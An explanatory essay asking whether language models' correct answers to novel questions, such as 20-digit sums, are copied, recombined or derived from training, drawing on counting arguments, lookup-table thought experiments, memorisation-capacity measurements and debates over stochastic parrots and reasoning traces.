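# Can a language model's finite knowledge answer unboundedly many questions, and are the answers drawn from its training?

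## What the question asks

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large but finite collection of writing, and it stores what it retains in a fixed number of numerical settings. Yet it often correctly answers questions that nobody has asked before. Where those answers come from matters for copyright and for how informative a test score is. It also bears on an older philosophical puzzle about what it takes to follow a rule.

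Addition makes a convenient first case. Suppose someone asks a model for 48210937556014892673 + 31774605289943018558, and the model replies 79985542845957911231, which is right. Nobody is likely to have written those two numbers side by side before. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ ordered pairs of 20-digit numbers. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) the Chinese company DeepSeek puts the training text of its larger V4 model at 33 trillion tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. Even if every one of those tokens had been a separate 20-digit sum, a pair picked at random would have had less than one chance in 10²⁶ of being among them. (The words "at random" matter. Somebody may well have added a row of twenty ones to a row of twenty twos.)

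Strong models can manage such sums. On 31 October 2026 Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon twenty sums each at 10, 30 and 100 digits, with their reasoning modes on, and they made no mistakes. This is a recent achievement. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave leading models of 2025 random sums and asked for just the answer, and most of the models had a noticeable error rate by 20 digits. Small models do far worse. In a pilot in *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model roughly a thousandth the size of DeepSeek's, solved 15% of 15-digit sums and no 20-digit ones, even though it could write out its working. On nearly every 20-digit sum, it reached the length limit before giving a final answer.

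A model can get the right answer by running code. Bie and colleagues also tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could do this, and it usually wrote a short Python program and copied out the result. In those cases, the Python interpreter did the addition. The source of the answer is puzzling only when the model produces the digits itself.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which usually contains 30,000 to 250,000 of them (Chang and Bergen, 2023, *Language Model Behavior*). Common words tend to have their own token, while rarer ones are split into several. GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). GPT-5 splits a run of digits into groups of three from the left, so the first number in the sum above becomes 482, 109, 375, 560,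 148, 926 and 73, with breaks in different places from where a person would put the commas.

A neural network, in effect an enormous formula, turns the input tokens into a prediction. Its parameters are the formula's adjustable numbers. DeepSeek's larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 49 billion of them to process any one token.

Training sets these numbers. They start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance. The network receives a stretch of the training text and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After enough repetitions, a network given "The cat is on the" will give a high probability to "mat". Engineers call this next-token prediction. No step stores the text for later use, though parameters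 that happen to hold a passage will predict it very well.

Developers usually continue training a model after this stage, which complicates the meaning of "training" in the question. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a second phase that uses selected examples from fields such as mathematics and coding, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and a scoring system rewards the better ones. The parameters are therefore shaped partly by text that no person wrote, and an answer could depend heavily on training without drawing on any human document.

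After training, the parameters are fixed. As Millière and Buckner point out, a model in use no longer learns in the ordinary sense. Unless it has outside tools, it can use only its parameters and the text in its context window.

To answer a question, the network reads it and gives each token in the vocabulary a probability. A small program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the lengthened text back in for the next one. This is sampling. Chang and Bergen list the usual ways of picking. Greedy sampling always takes the most probable token. Temperature sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, after a setting called the temperature has sharpened or flattened them. Other methods draw only from the *k* most probable tokens, or from the top tokens whose probabilities add up to some chosen total. Under plain random drawing, the probability of a whole answer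 *t*₁ … *t*ₙ to a question *q* is the product of its steps:

P(*t*₁ … *t*ₙ | *q*) = P(*t*₁ | *q*) × P(*t*₂ | *q*, *t*₁) × … × P(*t*ₙ | *q*, *t*₁ … *t*ₙ₋₁)

If the sum above takes seven tokens and the model has a 99% chance of choosing the right token at each step, it gets the entire answer right about 93% of the time. With the same parameters, it can also give different replies to the same question.

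Schoolchildren add from the right because carries move left, but a language model writes the answer from the left. The third group of digits in the answer, 428, is 375 + 052 plus a carried 1. That 1 comes from the next pair of groups, 560 + 899, whose sum the model has not yet written. The model must either compute the carry before it writes 428, or first write out some working and then read it back, as models with a reasoning mode do. In both cases the same frozen parameters produce every digit.

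### Copied, recombined, derived

An answer can depend on training in at least three ways. It may be copied, as when a model asked how *Moby-Dick* begins writes "Call me Ishmael." It may be recombined from parts of different documents. A model asked for a complaint to a landlord about a broken lift, in the style of a ship's log, can take the grievance from letters of complaint and the weather report from logbooks, and produce a page that matches no document although every phrase in it has a precedent. Or the answer may be derived, which means the network works it out by applying a procedure contained in its parameters. The 20-digit sum is derived if the network ran some method of adding columns on those digits.

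The "if" is necessary because one can't tell from a correct total how the model reached it. The labels can also overlap. Mohsenvand trained a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on a complete 242-row table for adding one column, covering every combination of carry, upper digit and lower digit, including blanks. An ordinary program then took the model through each sum one column at a time and recorded its output. All 100 test sums were correct, the longest with 1,000 digits per number. Every step repeats a row from training, but the finished sum appears nowhere in training. It seems fair to call the steps copied and the sum derived, so whether "the answer" came from training depends on how large a piece of it one means.

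Even a passage that matches the training text word for word may not have been copied, because the pattern can leave little choice about what comes next. A model that continues "Monday, Tuesday" with "Wednesday" matches many documents but need not be quoting any of them. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) sorts reproduced text into kinds and uses "reconstruct" for predictable boilerplate that a model can fill in from its general form.

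For this reason, "not in the training text" and "not stored in the parameters" are different claims. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that shows the difference. The researchers trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that a model could complete exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages word for word. Stricter filters, which also removed partial matches, reduced this to about 1%. Some of the passages that the new models could still complete had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data or shared shorter fragments with it, so the models could still store much of their content. Others followed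 a pattern, such as counting upwards, which a model could continue without a stored copy. It is also possible for a passage to be in the training text but not be recoverable from the parameters.

A question can be new without needing a new answer. Someone who asks for the capital of Mongolia in words nobody has used before will still get "Ulaanbaatar", which the model may have stored. Wu, Das and colleagues found that models can generalise from associations they first learned by rote, so an unfamiliar wording is weak evidence that the model worked out the answer.

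### What to count

"Unboundedly many answers" can mean several things, and the counts differ enormously. The loosest count is of different strings, or sequences of characters. "1234", "1,234" and "The answer is 1234." are three strings but one answer. Bie and colleagues had to allow for this in their marking scheme, so they removed commas, looked for the stretch of digits closest to the true total, and accepted all three. Random sampling easily produces new strings, because a different choice of one word early in a reply is enough.

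There can be far fewer different answers than questions. The 8 × 10³⁹ possible additions of two 20-digit numbers have only about 1.8 × 10²⁰ different totals, and an unlimited number of yes-or-no questions have only two possible answers. A lookup table (a store with one ready answer for each question) would still have to record which answer goes with each question.

Sheer quantity of output proves very little. Imagine a machine that repeats back whatever anyone types into it. Ask it for the capital of Peru, and it returns "What is the capital of Peru?" There is no longest question, so there is no limit to the number of different things this machine can put out, and a programmer could build it with one line of code. It knows nothing. (A real language model accepts only a limited length of text, so strictly speaking its possible inputs are finite in number, though there are far too many to list.)

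Counting only correct answers helps, but not enough. A second simple machine, which replies "yes" to everything, would be right every time if asked whether 7 is smaller than 8, whether 8 is smaller than 9, and so on without end. The 20-digit sums are a harder test because the right answer changes with the question, so a machine that ignores the question or repeats it will get essentially none of them right.

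Correctness also needs a standard, and the examples a model has seen do not supply one by themselves. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies to language models a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. If a person has never added numbers as large as 57, every sum they have done fits both addition and "quus", an operation that gives *x* + *y* when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The past sums therefore cannot be used to tell the two apart. The same is true of a model, with a higher threshold, because infinitely many rules fit all the sums in its training text but disagree about the next one. The total 79985542845957911231 is right by the standard of arithmetic as people practise it. If the model gives that total, we would like to know what in its construction or training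 led it to extend its examples the way people do.

Barman and colleagues conclude that success on a finite set of test questions does not establish that a model has acquired the rule. This is a severe standard of proof, since Kripke's puzzle originally raised the same doubt about people. But the practical worry is real. The three systems that made no mistakes at 100 digits missed five of Mohsenvand's sixty sums at 300 digits, and four of those five misses were complete but wrong answers.

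There are three views of cases like this one. The counting argument is that there are far more possible questions than answers a model could store, so most of its answers cannot be stored ones. The recombination view is that a new answer is still made of rearranged pieces of training material, however unfamiliar it looks. The third view is that models learn procedures. Training leaves a finite set of steps in the parameters, on this view, and the model uses them to work out answers to questions the training text never contained, much as a person can use one arithmetic method learned at school on any two numbers.

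## The counting argument, from lookup tables to language models

Philosophers and computer scientists worked out the counting argument years before large language models existed, while debating whether conversation can prove intelligence. The argument is strongest when applied to one specific set of questions, such as all additions of two 20-digit numbers.

1. The set contains *N* questions, and the model answers a share *p* of them correctly.
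2. A lookup table spends at least *b* bits on each answer it holds, a bit being the information in one yes-or-no choice.
3. The model's parameters can hold at most *C* bits, and so at most *C*/*b* such answers.
4. *C*/*b* is far smaller than *p* × *N*.
5. Therefore the model does not fetch most of its correct answers to these questions from a store of ready ones.

Nobody can ask all *N* questions to find *p*, but a tester can estimate it from a random sample. If the tester draws twenty questions at random and the model gets them all right, then *p* is very probably above 86%, because a model with a lower share would do this less than one time in twenty. The same bound holds whether the set has a thousand questions or 10⁴⁰.

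The size of *b* depends on how many answers are possible. Identifying one of the possible sums of two 20-digit numbers takes about 67 bits. A store that exploited patterns among the sums could use fewer bits, but it would then need some computation to recover each answer, so it would no longer be a lookup table.

### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block described the best-known lookup table in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He was attacking the idea, associated with the Turing test, that anything able to reply sensibly to whatever people type is intelligent. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block's lookup-table machine can reply sensibly to whatever people type, but he thought it had no intelligence at all.

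English has a finite number of words, so two parties could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, though the number is enormous. In Block's thought experiment, programmers go through them all and store on tape those in which one party's remarks all make sense, perhaps by imagining what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge replies with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on until the hour is up. A version that needs less storage arranges the conversations in a tree, with one prepared reply to each remark and a new branch for everything the judge might type next. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because any wit in its replies comes from the programmers.

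Block raised the counting objection himself. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and Block assumed, arbitrarily, as he admitted, that 10¹⁵ of them are meaningful. An hour-long test might take 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

He replied that this didn't matter. He took his opponents to be making a claim about the concept of intelligence, and a single counterexample refutes a claim of that kind if it is logically possible, however absurd it would be to build. (He also speculated that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, in which case the tapes could fit inside a head.)

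This may rescue Block's point about the concept, but it doesn't help explain how an actual machine works. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) grants that Block's machine is conceivable, then asks what follows if we assume only that the machine is physically possible. The table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Ruling out exponential storage, as he puts it, prohibits memorisation, so a physically possible machine that passes a long enough test must be doing something else. Shieber claims to have shown only that Block's counterexample fails, not that the machine is intelligent.

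Block had considered a similar amendment, which defines intelligence as the ability to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion. He replied that anyone who accepts it is no longer judging by behaviour alone, because whether a machine avoids the explosion is a fact about its internal workings. He is right, and the argument is useful here because it uses behaviour and a limit on size to reach a conclusion about those workings.

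### A table the size of the universe

In a later paper Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation the largest possible table could keep up. He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries 5 bits, which comes to β = 16.7 bits a second. Because the 5 bits are an estimate of how unpredictable English is, the calculation covers what people are likely to say and leaves out most of the gibberish they could type. There are then about 2^(β*t*) conversations of *t* seconds to prepare for. If a ball of radius *r* can store α*r*³ bits, the longest test the table can pass is

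*t* = log₂(α*r*³) / β

Shieber assumes a storage density of one bit per Planck volume, a cube with sides of about 10⁻³⁵ metres, and calls this a gross overestimate. He sets the radius to that of the universe, estimated from its age. These figures give 36.6 seconds. Ten times the radius would give 37.2 seconds, because each additional second multiplies the number of conversations by about 100,000.

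Even a 36.6-second test is too long, because a reply stored at the far edge of this machine would take nearly seven billion years to reach the judge. If the machine has to fetch its replies during the test, its radius in light-seconds can't exceed the test's length in seconds, and the limit drops to about 27 seconds. A ball one mile in radius could hold enough replies for a 23-second test at the same impossible density, or for a test of less than six seconds at a terabit per cubic centimetre.

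Could the programmers trim the table instead? Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, tries to be as helpful as he can. He limits the judge to 500 characters at a time and to the 10,000 commonest words, with a little room for invented names and punctuation. That still leaves around 10³⁶⁷ possible messages at every turn. For a conversation of fifty turns he puts the tree at about 10¹⁷,⁵⁰⁰ nodes. (Fifty factors of 10³⁶⁷ actually come to 10¹⁸,³⁵⁰, but nothing hangs on the difference.)

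McDermott insists that the table has to be exhaustive. Suppose the judge types "My name is Pradeep" and warns that a question about it will follow. A complete table needs one set of branches for Pradeep, another for Fred, another for Michio and so on, all identical except for the name. A single set would be enough if the program could store the name in a slot, but a program that stores a name and reads it back later is doing more than looking up replies. Every trick that shrinks the table replaces some storage with processing, and McDermott sees no short list of tricks that would shrink it much.

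McDermott also asks where the table's entries would come from. In the usual version, somebody thinks through every conversation in advance, so the table only plays back other people's thinking. He thinks the table might instead be a mechanical rewriting of a program that models a mind, in which case we couldn't simply assume that it is unintelligent. A table of sums in a language model would raise the same problem, because the totals would have to come from the training text, which has room for only a tiny fraction of them.

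### The Summation Room

Conversations are hard to count because nobody can say exactly which replies are sensible. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque avoided this problem by using arithmetic instead. He adapted the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following the instructions in a book. In Levesque's Summation Room, a person who can't add receives messages containing twenty 10-digit numbers and has to send back the total, also with the help of a book. Levesque's argument depends on what kind of book it is.

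Book A is a lookup table for the sums of twenty numbers. It has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and the divisions continue through the twentieth number, where the total is given. Book A therefore needs 10²⁰⁰ entries, while Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at 10¹⁰⁰. Keeping only part of the book would not help. A selection of 10²⁰ entries was near the limit of what anyone could store in 2009, and the chance that it would include a randomly chosen list is one in 10¹⁸⁰.

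Book B is the size of a pamphlet. It contains a 10 × 10 table with the sums of single digits, and four procedures:

- PROC1 looks up two digits in the table, so that 7 and 8 give 15.
- PROC2 adds one digit to a three-digit number by using PROC1 three times. To add 7 to 158, the person looks up 7 and 8, gets 15, and keeps the 5. The left-over 1 and the next digit, 5, give 06, of which the person keeps the 6. The left-over 0 and the remaining 1 give 01. The answer is 165.
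- PROC3 adds up a column of twenty digits by using PROC2 twenty times.
- PROC4 applies PROC3 to each of the ten columns, starting from the right. If a column comes to 093, the person writes down the 3 and starts the next column from 009.

Book B requires 600 look-ups in a table of 100 entries, while Book A requires one look-up in a table of 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque says that a person who had memorised Book B would be adding, even if they had never heard of addition and didn't know the marks were numbers, but a person who had memorised Book A would not.

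Other books fall between these two. Book D works like Book B but takes the digits two at a time, using a 100 × 100 table, so it does column addition in base 100. Book C comes with a device that holds the sum of every pair of 10-digit numbers, 10²⁰ entries in all, and so treats a 10-digit number as a single digit. Adding in binary would need only a 2 × 2 table. As the stored table grows from 4 entries to 100, to 10,000 and to 10²⁰, the procedure takes fewer steps. With Book A, the person only has to turn to the right page.

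Table and procedure thus differ by degree, and Levesque doesn't think the table's size settles whether someone is adding. He cares whether the method would extend, with trivial changes, to more numbers or longer ones. Book B might need one more page, but Book A would have to be replaced with a new book. He adds that someone who only had to add two 10-digit numbers, and did it with one use of Book C's device, would not be adding either, because that single step doesn't suggest how to extend the method. The small model that Mohsenvand trained on a 242-row table of columns is close to Book B, with an ordinary program in place of the procedures.

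Levesque then argues that, once a complete table is ruled out, the only way left to get the totals right is to split the numbers into parts, work on the parts and combine the results, and that any such method counts as addition. This is persuasive for a method that is always right, but less so for a language model that gets, say, 90% of its sums right, because the model might be using a patchwork of rules of thumb that each work for only some sums.

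### What the parameters can hold

To apply this to a language model, we need to know how much it can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this in *How much do language models memorize?* They first had to separate memorisation from competence. If the training text contains the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" with its 31-digit answer, a model that later gives the answer may have memorised it or calculated it.

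Their definition relies on compression. A model that gives a passage probability P can be turned into a code in which the passage takes −log₂ P bits, so the better the model predicts a text, the shorter the code. Let θ be a reference model that stands for the general pattern of the data, and let θ̂ be the trained model in question. The trained model's memorisation of a passage *x* is

mem(*x*) = H(*x* | θ) − H(*x* | θ, θ̂)

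where H(*x* | θ) is the length of *x* in bits with only the reference model to hand, and H(*x* | θ, θ̂) is its length with both. Say the reference model gives a passage a chance of one in a million, which is about 20 bits, and the trained model gives it one in a thousand, about 10 bits. The trained model then holds about 10 bits on that passage that the general pattern doesn't account for. If the reference model already predicts the passage well, there is little left to save, and the trained model's success counts as generalisation.

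To measure how much a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models, with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random sequences that have no general pattern to learn. They drew each sequence's 64 tokens uniformly and independently from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits, each sequence carried 704, and no sequence helped predict another. They then trained the models on increasingly large collections of these sequences. Models with enough capacity memorised the small collections completely. As the collections grew, the total amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter across model sizes.

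A model with 6.86 million 16-bit parameters stored at most 2.5 × 10⁷ bits, enough for about 36,000 of the random sequences. Using 32-bit parameters instead raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision stored no data. The researchers describe their figures as lower bounds because training may not find the best parameter values.

They then repeated the experiment with deduplicated web text, which a model can store in less space by learning what passages have in common. As they increased the amount of text, memorisation (measured against a larger reference model) rose at first. Once the text contained more information than the model could store, memorisation of particular passages fell, and the model got better at predicting text outside its training set. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store passages individually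 has to share information between them. Models trained on the largest sets could still complete some training passages word for word, but they completed unseen passages at almost exactly the same rate, so those completions are not evidence of stored copies.

The counting argument alone gives only an upper limit on how much a model can store. This experiment adds evidence that models trained on more text than they can store do more than memorize copies until they run out of room. But the evidence comes from small models and short passages, in data without the repetition found in real training sets.

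The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter was measured only on models of up to 20 million parameters. Morris and colleagues checked it indirectly on a larger model. They fitted a formula, with capacity as one of its inputs, that predicts how well an observer can tell training passages from other text, and its predictions for a model with 1.5 billion parameters came within 4 points out of 100. They note that their estimate is somewhat higher than the one Allen-Zhu and Li made in 2024, which was around 2 bits per parameter. The two estimates need not conflict, because storing a fact so that a model can answer a question with it may well take more capacity than storing a string so that the model only assigns it a higher probability.

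If the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter holds for a model with 70 billion parameters, the model can store about 2.5 × 10¹¹ bits. Each total takes 67 bits, so the model could store about 4 × 10⁹ of the 8 × 10³⁹ sums of two 20-digit numbers. That is at most about one in 2 × 10³⁰, without counting the space needed to record which question each total belongs to. With Allen-Zhu and Li's figure, the share would be about half as large.

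Going from 20 million parameters to 70 billion is an extrapolation by a factor of 3,500, but the conclusion holds by a wide enough margin to tolerate it. With 16-bit parameters, the entire model is a file of 1.1 × 10¹² bits, and a file can't hold more information than its own length. Even if every bit were used to store sums, there would be room for only about 17 billion of them. For long sums, the argument therefore works from the size of the file alone, without an estimate of the model's capacity.

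The measured capacity does matter for shorter numbers. There are 8.1 × 10⁹ ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, and a full table of their sums would take about 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits, a little over half of the model's capacity. At six digits, the table would need more than sixty times the capacity. So counting alone can't show that a model of this size computes three-digit sums, because it could have memorized them all using very little of its capacity.

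The same is true of many arbitrary facts, which can't be derived from other facts. A date of birth takes about 15 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model could store one for everyone alive, if it stored nothing else and the names took up no space. A model can know many such facts just by storing them, so the amount it knows doesn't show that it works things out.

### Combinations of skills

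*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) makes a similar count for ordinary language, which people ask of a language model more often than arithmetic. It treats understanding a text as using several basic skills together, such as working out what a pronoun refers to or following a metaphor. With 10,000 such skills, there are about 4 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose four. The training text may well include examples of every skill, but Arora and Goyal argue that it can include only a small fraction of the combinations. A model that is competent at even 10% of the combinations must therefore be competent at some that were not in its training text.

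They also have a theory of why larger models should be able to do this. It assumes the scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to experiments that relate a model's prediction error to its size and the amount of its training text. When both increase tenfold, the avoidable part of the error falls by roughly half. Arora and Goyal also assume that each piece of text requires a few randomly chosen skills, and that a model's mistakes on comprehension questions closely follow its avoidable error. They derive from this that competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. A model ten times larger should handle combinations of roughly twice as many skills. The theory does not describe how the network gains this ability, and writers don't actually choose their skills at random.

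The count is also difficult because one piece of text can illustrate many combinations of skills at once. A long article that uses twenty skills contains 4,845 different sets of four, so a training corpus covers far more combinations than it has articles. The count is more reliable for short texts, which don't have room for a dozen skills beyond those requested.

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) built a test on this principle in *SKILL-MIX*. They collected 101 skills that have a Wikipedia entry or listing, from modus ponens to the red herring, and 100 fairly uncommon topics, such as sewing and duelling. The tester picks *k* skills and one topic at random and asks for a few sentences that use all the skills. This is hard for people too: the researchers themselves took more than seven minutes on average when *k* was 4. Three skills were too many for most 2023 models. GPT-4 did best, and the researchers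 judged that it still performed reasonably with five. They estimated that at least a third of its correct answers at *k* = 5, and most of them at *k* = 6, combined skills and a topic that had never appeared together in its training text. They found no similar evidence for any other model at the time.

These estimates can't rest on the number of combinations alone. With 101 skills and 100 topics there are about 8 × 10⁹ possible tasks at *k* = 5, and a modern training corpus is large enough that it might cover a good many of them. Suppose that a model answers a share *s* of the tasks correctly, and that the training text contains an example for at most a share *u*. In the worst case the model succeeds wherever there was an example. The share of its correct answers that are new is then still

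at least (*s* − *u*) / *s* = 1 − *u*/*s*

If *s* were 15% and *u* were 10%, for example, at least a third of the correct answers would be new. If *u* were as large as *s*, the inequality would not guarantee that any were new.

Anyone without access to the training text has to estimate *u* from how rare the skills and topics are. The simplest way is to multiply their frequencies, as though they occurred independently. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each skill appears in one passage in 100 and the topic in one passage in 100,000. A given set of five skills on that topic should then appear once in 10¹⁵ passages, so a corpus of 10¹² passages probably has no example. But skills tend to occur together, and someone arguing dishonestly may well use a red herring and a self-serving excuse in the same passage. If each of the other four skills is ten times as likely when the first is present,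 the same corpus should contain about ten examples.

The value of *s* is also uncertain, because GPT-4 did much of the marking, including marking its own answers. Yu and colleagues also used LLaMA-2-70B as a marker and had people check a sample. A lenient marker would make both *s* and the estimated share of new answers too high. Most models did much worse when the researchers removed 17 skills that are common in web text, which suggests that familiarity with those skills had been helping them.

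Even if we accept the estimates, they are evidence only against the idea that the model retrieves stored passages. A model could still produce a new combination of familiar skills from familiar pieces.

### Questions possible and questions asked

The counting argument rules out a complete table for any large enough set of questions. It would also imply that most of a language model's answers are not memorised, as people often conclude, if questions were drawn evenly from all the possible ones. But people ask the same questions over and over, so this broader conclusion doesn't follow.

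A hypothetical service answers a million questions in a day, with the invented frequencies below. In this example, the model has stored answers to the stock and occasional questions and works out the rest.

| Kind of question (invented figures) | Different questions | Times each is asked | Answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 1,000 | 600 | 600,000 |
| Occasional | 100,000 | 3 | 300,000 |
| One-off | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
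| Total | 201,000 | | 1,000,000 |

In this example, 90% of the answers the model gives are stored. About half of the different questions people asked that day have a stored answer, but almost none of the questions they could have asked do. At 1,000 bits each, the stored answers take up about 1/2,500 of the capacity of the 70-billion-parameter model. Whether most of the model's answers are memorised therefore depends on whether we count the answers it gives in a day or all the answers it could give.

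The result depends on the frequencies, and we can't determine the real ones from the counting argument. The argument also doesn't show that a model stores an answer just because it could, since the model might work out 7 + 8 afresh every time.

This is a good reason to test models on questions drawn at random from a very large set, as Bie and colleagues did with their sums. The draw makes the chance of hitting a stored answer negligible, and then success does show that something other than a table is at work. It shows this for the kind of question in the test. A model that adds random 20-digit numbers correctly might still be reciting when someone asks it about the causes of the First World War. (Learning theory uses counting for another purpose, to bound a model's error on new data by the number of different models that its parameters could encode.)

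We also can't infer how a model adds from the fact that it has no complete table. Many of Levesque's books would fit into a language model. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three, so a model like it might in principle add in base 1,000, using a million memorised sums of three-digit groups and a rule for carrying. In a model with 70 billion parameters, that table would take up about one part in 20,000 of its capacity. The model might instead add one digit at a time, using a table of 100 entries, or use a mixture of partial methods that doesn't resemble any of the books. We can't tell from a model's capacity which method it uses, since any of them would fit easily.

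## The case that new answers are training material rearranged

The recombination view got its best-known name from a paper about the harms of language models. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, describe such a model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has observed in training. It follows probabilistic information about how the forms combine, they write, but "without any reference to meaning". ("Stochastic" means random.)

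They argue that a language pairs forms, such as the written word "dog", with meanings, while the training data contains only forms. People who talk to each other also intend to convey something and keep a rough idea of what the other person knows and believes, but a model trained on text never had a listener. They conclude that if its output seems coherent, it is because readers look for a speaker's meaning in any language they know.

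This is compatible with the output being new, since stitching old pieces together can make something new. But it combines a claim about where the pieces come from with a claim about meaning, and people have argued about the slogan ever since without agreeing on which claim they are discussing. The blog post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* calls the critique "philosophically undead" because it is refuted on some readings and still valid on others.

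Models now add 100-digit numbers, so one version of the case has not lasted. A comment on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* recalls an earlier paper which held that completing "Three plus five equals" is beyond "any pure LM". A defender might answer that today's models, after reinforcement learning, are no longer pure. The same comment quotes a later defence by one of the 2021 paper's authors, who says that parroting is "central to how LLMs learn" because training rewards the model for predicting the next piece of text. This describes training accurately but leaves open what a network has to do to predict well.

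### Compression, retrieval and stored programs

In the *New Yorker* in 2023, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG file saves space by discarding some of a photograph's detail, and the software that opens it fills in plausible values. As Willison (2023) summarizes Chiang's argument, ChatGPT compresses a vast amount of information, loses much of it, and fills the gaps by interpolating grammatical text. On this view, people enjoy ChatGPT because it gives them a "blur" tool for paragraphs.

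A model must lose much of the information in its training text. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter in small models. If that figure also held for DeepSeek's larger V4 model, V4 could store about a sixth of a bit for each token of its training text, whereas Shieber estimated that English contains 5 bits of information a word.

*Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a blog post replying to Chiang, says he picked the wrong kind of compression. It treats everything people have written as a random sample of what they could have written. On this account, training removes the randomness, much as a factory removes the water from orange juice, and sampling puts some back. The output is another text of the same general kind and need not be a blurred copy of an existing one.

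The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, says that language models perform "universal approximate retrieval". A model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, whereas a database returns a stored record exactly. The model therefore recombines pieces of its training text, and it isn't guaranteed to reproduce even an answer it has memorised. Kambhampati thinks this explains both the creativity people admire in these models and the falsehoods people complain about.

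Kambhampati's group tested this with Blocks World, a standard puzzle for planning programs in which stacks of blocks are rearranged through a series of permitted moves. GPT-4 found a correct plan about 30% of the time. The researchers then gave the objects and actions obscure names without changing the puzzle's structure. Renaming doesn't affect ordinary planning programs, but GPT-4's performance collapsed, as one would expect if it had been relying on similar puzzles in its training text.

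In *Representation in large language models* (2025), the philosopher Cameron Yetman argues that models use internal states that stand in for features of a problem, as well as the memorisation and "stochastic table look-up" that some people think account for everything a model does. He associates such states with robust behaviour, which survives small changes in conditions. GPT-4's planning was not robust to a change of names, but this is evidence about one model on one kind of task. A system can use a general method in arithmetic while relying on familiar wording in planning.

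In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a richer kind of store. He begins with word2vec, a program from 2013 that represented each word as a list of numbers, or a point in a space. It was trained only to place words that often occur together close to each other, but subtracting "man" from the point for "king" and adding "woman" gave a point close to "queen". The same step turned other male nouns into female ones.

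Chollet thinks large language models have learned millions of far more complicated transformations, which he calls vector programs. If someone types "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", the opening words act as a key that fetches a program, and the poem and Shakespeare's name are its inputs. Because the programs lie in a continuous space, a slightly different request fetches a slightly different program, and the model can blend neighbouring ones. A user can therefore get "a lot more than you put into it" out of this database, though Chollet warns that some of the output will be false or meaningless.

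A stored program that works on a new poem is very close to what this report calls a learned procedure. Chollet's account differs from the third view on tasks that no stored program or blend of stored programs fits. A model that can only retrieve stored programs should fail on these tasks, and Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test for such failures.

### After reasoning models

Kambhampati's planning tests used models from 2022 and 2023, before reasoning models came out. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) concludes that reasoning models have shown earlier assumptions to be "more fragile than previously thought". In 2024 Kambhampati wanted to pair each model with an external verifier that would check the model's proposed solutions. Developers have moved part of that checking into training, and in mathematics and programming they can train reasoning models with an external checker.

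He had already responded to the suggestion that extra training might help, writing that further training on planning problems and their solutions merely converts planning into retrieval from memory. He may be right about particular models. As a general principle, though, this would mean that no improvement through training could count against the view, because every improvement would be treated as better retrieval. Renaming the blocks is a fairer test because a model could pass it.

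By 2025 the argument had moved to the intermediate tokens that models write before answering. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge in *Position* (2025) that producing these tokens has become a standard way to improve results on reasoning tasks. They object to calling them "reasoning traces", because the name implies that they resemble the steps a person would take and show how the model reached its answer. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) likewise accepts that the traces seem to help, but denies that users can read them as an explanation. Neither argument depends on the older claim that models can't produce correct plans.

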